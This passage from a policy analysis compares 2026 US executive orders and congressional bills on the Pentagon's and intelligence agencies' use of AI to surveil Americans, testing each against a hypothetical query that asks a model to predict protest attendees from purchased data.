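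Biden's rules would not have stopped mass analysis. They barred agencies from tracking people "solely" for protesting, but an agency could usually offer another reason. The rules, as quoted by the Brennan Center, also let agencies waive safeguards that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Patel called the rules an important step that left too much to the agencies' discretion.

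Trump's memorandum rescinded the earlier rules in June 2026. It bars national-security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and requires their use of AI always to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a turn toward caution by an administration that had given AI companies a fairly free hand. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, because the memorandum contains no list of banned uses and no required safeguards. EPIC has the better argument on surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance only repeats existing law, and the ban on "unauthorized" surveillance adds little when the agencies' own leaders can authorize it.

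EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens" rather than "U.S. persons", the usual term, which also covers permanent residents. This is probably a smaller problem than it looks, because the memorandum requires agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law, and a president cannot remove permanent residents' statutory rights through the wording of a memorandum. The wording could matter more for internal protections that exist only as policy.

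The memorandum left the details to a governance policy, which the White House budget office and a committee on national-security computer systems had to issue within 90 days, by September 3. It also called for a classified annex on the same schedule. The policy was supposed to follow the government's civilian AI rules where appropriate. Those rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess its effects on the public, so a policy that followed them closely could restore a good part of what Trump rescinded. The White House does not appear to have published the policy by early December 2026, though it may have issued it privately.

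People outside the government will not be able to enforce the policy, whatever it turns out to require. The memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable in court, which is normal for presidential directives. A president can also replace the memorandum as easily as Trump replaced Biden's.

### Who checks the agencies?

The FBI's record is the strongest evidence for internal rules, although it also shows their main weakness. The court that oversees Section 702 found "persistent and widespread" violations of the bureau's search rules. FBI employees had run searches on people arrested during protests and on political donors. The FBI then tightened its procedures. According to the government's transparency reports, its searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, before Congress changed the law in 2024.

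So an agency can reform itself without a new statute. But the FBI reformed after a court reviewed and criticized its searches, and when Section 702 was due to expire unless Congress renewed it. Neither pressure applies to purchased data or to collection under Executive Order 12333, which has no expiration date.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to fill some of this gap. Congress created it as an independent agency to review counterterrorism programs, and its members can see classified material. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one member, too few for the quorum the board needs to open new investigations. Defenders of the removals would say that people who exercise executive power should answer to the president. That may be right as constitutional law, but it weakens the claim that the executive branch can provide its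 own independent check.

The Brennan Center also notes that the Pentagon has halved the staff of its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees much of its weapons testing. The cut is weaker evidence about surveillance, because the office mostly tests whether systems work, and one that works can still search the data of people it should leave alone.

Secrecy makes all of these checks harder to judge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes any use of generative AI for mass government surveillance, partly because secrecy keeps the public and lawmakers from finding out when the models make mistakes (Guariglia 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*). Officials can answer that the congressional intelligence committees receive classified briefings, and that publishing a tool's failures would help the people it is meant to catch. That answer is reasonable for a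 tool aimed at foreign spies, but less so for one that sorts through data on millions of Americans, most of whom will never learn if a model makes a mistake about them.

### The Army's files on Americans

During the Vietnam War, an Army program called CONUS Intel monitored and infiltrated civil rights organizations, antiwar demonstrations and women's liberation groups. The program had about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. The Army had started gathering the information partly to prepare for sending troops to riots, but it collected far more than that required.

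In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that activists could not sue over the Army's surveillance of civilians merely because the program's existence discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a more specific injury, which is difficult for people who don't know what information the Army has collected about them.

Defenders of the current system can fairly reply that Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's procedures were written after those abuses came to light, partly in response to them. Intelligence officers now receive training in rules that did not exist in 1968. By Patel's own account, the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, not the Pentagon, have so far been the main agencies acting against the administration's domestic opponents.

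Patel worries that the distinction between foreign and domestic targets could break down again. In 2025 Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines into six American cities to police protests. The administration has also designated foreign groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, as terrorist organizations, and any American group connected to them could become a subject of foreign-intelligence work. Patel shows that the Pentagon could use such a connection to investigate Americans, but offers no evidence that it has. But 1,500 agents could follow only a limited number of people, and a language model would remove much of that limit.

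How much weight to give the Army's history depends partly on values. Michael asks Americans to trust the military, and most of its intelligence officers may well deserve that trust. The civil-liberties groups want rules that would hold even under an untrustworthy president or defense secretary, and they accept that such rules will sometimes slow honest analysts. Officials see that delay as dangerous because an attack that analysts find too late also harms Americans.

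Whether a statute would age badly, as the officials worry, depends partly on how it is drafted. The 1978 law ran into trouble because it depended on how a message traveled. A law that required a stated reason before an analyst looked into a particular American would depend much less on the technology, and Congress could leave the technical details to rules that agencies update every year. Repealing a statute would also take a public vote in Congress, whereas Trump rescinded Biden's safeguards with one sentence in a memorandum.

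## What would the bills in Congress forbid, and who supports them?

Suppose a Defense Department analyst has bought location and browsing data covering a whole city and, without suspecting anyone in particular, asks a language model which residents are likely to join a protest next week. Current law does not clearly forbid the query, but several proposals that members of Congress made in 2026 might.

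Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on March 17. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, followed on June 2 with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656). Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707) on June 8.

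The Senate Armed Services Committee was then finishing its National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the Department of Defense. The committee's Republican majority agreed to include most of the Coons–Reed text in that bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In the House, Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House version of the defense bill.

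| Text | What the Pentagon could not do with AI | Exceptions | Would it stop the protest query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Monitor, track, profile or target people in the US without "an individualized, articulable legal basis" | None for surveillance | Yes |
| Gillibrand | Identify, track, score or keep files on U.S. persons in the country | Cybersecurity, specific threats to the Pentagon, consent | Yes, unless a threat exception applies |
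| Coons–Reed | Monitor, track, profile or target people in the US without a probable-cause warrant | Other statutes; activities that follow "applicable provisions of law" | Doubtful |
| Senate NDAA | The same, but without the warrant wording | The same, and the ban may cover only lethal weapons | Probably not |
| Foushee | Spend money on AI surveillance that "would require a warrant" or would violate the Privacy Act | Lawful foreign intelligence | Perhaps, through the Privacy Act |

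All five apply only to the Department of Defense, so an analyst at the FBI or CIA could still run the query.

### Slotkin and Gillibrand

Slotkin's bill would bar an analyst from having a model rank all the residents of a city, because it requires an "individualized" legal basis and the analyst has no separate legal reason to look at each resident. Buying the data would not avoid the ban, which applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". The bill would also forbid using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, even with a legal basis. The word "solely" weakens this second ban, as it does in Biden's rules, because an official can name another purpose.

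Slotkin's bill does not require a warrant. It does not define "legal basis," so the Pentagon's lawyers would be the first to interpret the phrase. A legal basis might be a reason that the Pentagon's own procedures recognize, such as a person's contact with a foreign target, and no judge would have to approve it. An intelligence agency could probably work under this rule without much trouble. The Secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons but not its limits on surveillance. The bill does not require logging or reporting of surveillance, or set penalties for breaking the surveillance limits, so outsiders might never learn of a violation.

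Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to match an American's identity across datasets, infer routines, map contacts, assign a "predictive assessment" or maintain a dossier. The protest query assigns a predictive assessment to every resident and would probably involve several of the other banned steps. The bill protects only U.S. persons in the country, so it leaves out foreign students, whom Slotkin's bill covers.

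This bill has the best enforcement provisions of the five. Where an exception allows the Pentagon to use an AI application to analyze Americans, an official at the under secretary level or higher would have to approve the application in writing. The Pentagon would have to test it before use and keep records that investigators can audit. It would also have to notify Congress 15 days before first using that category of application, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances.

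A commander who wanted to run the protest query would probably cite the exception for "force protection", which means keeping troops and bases safe. It requires a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the department's people or property. If troops were already patrolling the city, the commander might describe the march as such a threat. The word "specific" should rule out a search of every resident, but the exception could allow a search of a group that had threatened soldiers.

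Gillibrand's bill may also forbid too much. It allows activity that federal law expressly authorizes and that has a documented reason, but this exception appears inside the last item on the list, which concerns selecting people for investigation. If it applies only to that item, the NSA could not use AI to map the contacts of an American who was helping a foreign group plan an attack on a shopping mall, even with a court order. The counterintelligence exception would not apply, because the mall is not Pentagon property. Gillibrand probably did not intend this, and moving a few words would fix it, but officials can fairly cite the current text as an example of a ban that blocks legitimate work.

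Another clause in the bill forbids the Pentagon to analyze commercial data with AI "for the primary purpose of circumventing" other privacy protections. An agency could answer that it bought the data because the data was useful, so most of the bill's protection would come from its list of forbidden steps.

### The surveillance clause in the Senate defense bill

Liang describes the Senate committee's text as less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, and its wording is weaker than that description suggests. It would forbid the Secretary of Defense to use AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people in the United States, or for analyzing information about them in ways "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution". Like Slotkin's bill, it applies regardless of where the data came from. But it exempts "activities conducted in accordance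 with applicable provisions of law".

The clause is most naturally read as letting the Pentagon profile people in the United States with AI as long as the profiling is legal. The protest query is not clearly illegal now, and the clause would not change that. The term "any lawful use", which Hegseth ordered into the department's AI contracts, has much the same effect.

A defender of the clause could reply that "applicable provisions of law" means a law that authorizes the activity, not merely the absence of a law against it, which would give the ban some force. However, the list of prohibitions already opens with an exception for anything "provided in another statute", so the later exception adds nothing if it also covers only statutes. Pentagon lawyers could therefore argue that it must also cover rules that are not statutes, such as Executive Order 12333 and the procedures under it, which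 let the department's intelligence agencies buy and analyze data today.

The Coons–Reed bill was stricter. For the same monitoring, it required both an individualized legal basis and "a warrant obtained based on probable cause of a crime". On its own, the warrant requirement would stop the protest query and much ordinary intelligence work, since a foreign spy's American contact may have committed no crime. Coons and Reed may have added the exception for lawful activities to protect that work. But even in their version, the exception was broad enough to undo much of the warrant requirement, and the committee then removed the requirement and kept the exception.

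The committee also added a subsection that limits the "requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. A model that ranks likely protesters is neither, so the surveillance ban might not apply to it.

There is a decent argument against that reading. The section lists its "prohibitions" separately from its "requirements", and it requires privacy assessments for some AI that handles personal data, which would be odd in a law only about weapons. Courts also try to avoid readings that leave a provision with almost no effect. But in ordinary English a prohibition is a kind of requirement, and the dispute might never reach a court. Under another rule of construction, the section does not prevent "the lawful use of military capabilities and platforms".

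The clause would still put into statute the principle that the origin of data does not matter. If the Supreme Court held that agencies need a warrant to buy location data, the clause would bar the Pentagon from using AI on data bought without one. But the Constitution would already forbid the purchase, so the clause would add little.

### Why a ban tied to warrants may miss the query

Foushee's amendment would cut off money for any AI system used for domestic surveillance that "would require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment" if a police officer did it. Its definition of domestic surveillance is broad and includes profiling and "predictive analytics", so the protest query counts. It is unclear whether the query meets the warrant test, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether an agency needs a warrant to buy data. The Fourth Amendment also mostly governs how the government gets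 information, so if the purchase was lawful, a Pentagon lawyer would say that asking a model about the data afterward is not a new search.

The comparison with a police officer makes it harder for the Pentagon to argue that intelligence work is exempt from the usual warrant rule, as the DIA suggested in its 2021 memo. But the amendment also preserves "lawful foreign intelligence activities", so the Pentagon can still make that argument whenever an analyst can point to a foreign connection.

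The amendment may bar the query on another ground, because it also prohibits AI surveillance that would violate the Privacy Act of 1974. That law generally forbids agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute authorizes the records or they fall within an authorized law-enforcement activity. A list of likely protesters, based on their visits to earlier rallies, looks very much like such a record. The Pentagon might argue that a prediction is not a record of anything the person has done. If that argument fails, the list is already illegal, and Foushee's amendment would add a ban on paying for the system that produces it.

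The House Armed Services Committee's own bill, H.R. 8800, does less. According to Liang, it requires the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous systems and military AI, and leaves more to the department's judgment. Nothing Liang describes in the bill would stop the query. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would not stop it either. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes that bill as an accountability framework for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with a clear chain of command.

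### Limiting the data instead

Some older proposals, such as the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, do not mention AI. That act would bar law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many of the records they would otherwise need a court order to get, including data collected from people's phones. It would cover the FBI and the CIA, which the military AI bills do not. If the analyst worked for the DIA, the act would have barred the agency from buying the phone data. The act might not cover Special Operations Command, the buyer in the best-known military case, because the command is neither a law-enforcement agency nor an intelligence agency.

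A ban on purchases also would not limit what agencies do with data they already hold, or with Americans' messages they collect while targeting foreigners. As well as restricting purchases, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which members of both parties introduced in 2023, would require warrants for most searches for Americans in Section 702 data and extend similar limits to collection under Executive Order 12333.

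Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 because Congress could not settle the same dispute over warrants. A warrant rule would need careful drafting to cover asking a model to find everyone who wrote about a protest. Schiff's S. 4402 would require a report on the use of AI to analyze raw data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The report would not cover the protest query, which uses purchased data, but it could show Congress whether agencies already run similar searches on intercepted messages, which is now a matter of guesswork.

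### The intelligence bill

The Intelligence Authorization Act, S. 4615, sets policy for all the intelligence agencies. Its 11 AI sections mostly require reviews, research and reports, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). One section would require the Director of National Intelligence to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. That requirement should cover a new NSA tool for predicting protests, but the section would not give the committees power to stop the tool.

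Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, led some of these measures. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, a release from his office, says they bring transparency and accountability to the agencies' use of AI, including in potentially lethal decisions. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, an earlier defense act already requires intelligence agencies to track the "lawfulness" of their AI, among other qualities, but this does little to limit activity that the law permits.

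The bill's strictest limit is Section 506, which, according to the committee's report, would prohibit the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis from collecting any information on U.S. persons, with or without AI. If an analyst in that office bought a city's location data to look for protesters, the purchase itself would break the law. Another section would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, making it harder for any agency to classify a purely domestic search as intelligence work.

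The committee's directions would still let the Homeland Security office check whether a violent extremist or group in the United States has ties to foreign terrorists. Because alleged antifa affiliates in Europe have been designated as terrorists, officials might use that allowance to examine some protest groups. Section 506 also covers only one office in the department, so it leaves out Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

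### Who supports limits, and on whom

Democrats wrote all the separate AI bills discussed here. Slotkin explained that "Congress is behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI", in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). Several of the sponsors have worked in or overseen the national-security agencies. Their bills are based on the premise that the military should use AI widely, and Slotkin's calls for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" it.

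The Republicans on the Armed Services Committee accepted a surveillance clause only after the warrant wording was removed. Their edits suggest they were willing to restate existing law but not to tighten it. The committee also replaced the Coons–Reed phrase "continuous and rigorous human oversight" with "appropriate human oversight".

Republicans on the Intelligence Committee take a harder line, at least on some agencies. In the committee's report, Chairman Tom Cotton and four Republican colleagues argue that intelligence offices strayed into domestic affairs under President Biden. They cite the Homeland Security office's work on domestic terrorism and its part in a short-lived disinformation board. They say the ban on collecting information about Americans protects privacy, and they want intelligence agencies to leave purely domestic matters to law enforcement. It is hard to see why that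 principle should apply to analysts at Homeland Security but not at the Pentagon. The five Republicans also say that the new limits on a related counterterrorism center should not hinder the Trump administration's campaign against drug cartels.

Congress divided differently in older votes. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 to 199, with 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favor. The Biden White House opposed it, and the Senate never voted on it. Days earlier, an amendment to require a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans had failed in a 212 to 212 tie, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favor. Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, and Jim Himes, its senior Democrat, both opposed it.

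Privacy-minded Republicans such as Senator Mike Lee and Representative Warren Davidson have worked with Democrats such as Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Zoe Lofgren, against defenders of the agencies in both parties. The AI bills may look more partisan partly because they grew out of a dispute between a company and a Republican administration. A party's trust in the agencies also seems to depend somewhat on who is president. Biden's officials fought a data-purchase limit that many Democrats now want, and Cotton's examples of abuse all come from Biden's term.

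The Intelligence Committee's votes on May 20 fit neither pattern neatly. The committee approved the bill 14 to 3, with Democrats Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff opposed. It rejected, 9 to 8, a Wyden amendment to stop intelligence contractors from collecting and selling certain location data, with every Republican against it and everyone else for it. Wyden described the amendment as a way to stop contractors from selling the locations of intelligence officers, so a senator could support it for security reasons alone, rather than to protect Americans' privacy. The previous year's bill included a similar provision.

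Wyden and Heinrich wrote that they opposed the bill because they were concerned about certain classified activities and the committee had refused to debate them. They could not say publicly what the activities were. Their objection is a reason to doubt that secret briefings always provide effective oversight, but it is not evidence that any agency is using AI to search Americans' data.

### Where the defense bill stands

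The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 5, and the Senate committee reported S. 4784 on June 15. By mid-July, senators were filing floor amendments, according to the Congressional Record, and the surveillance clause still had to pass the full Senate and survive negotiations with the House. Liang wrote that summer that final passage of the Senate committee's AI rules was uncertain.

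House and Senate negotiators normally agree on a single text before the final votes, and they can keep the clause, drop it or rewrite it. If the final law kept the Senate's wording, the protest query would probably be as legal as it is now. Restoring the requirement for an individualized legal basis would change that only if negotiators also narrowed the exemption for lawful activities and made clear that the ban covers more than lethal weapons.
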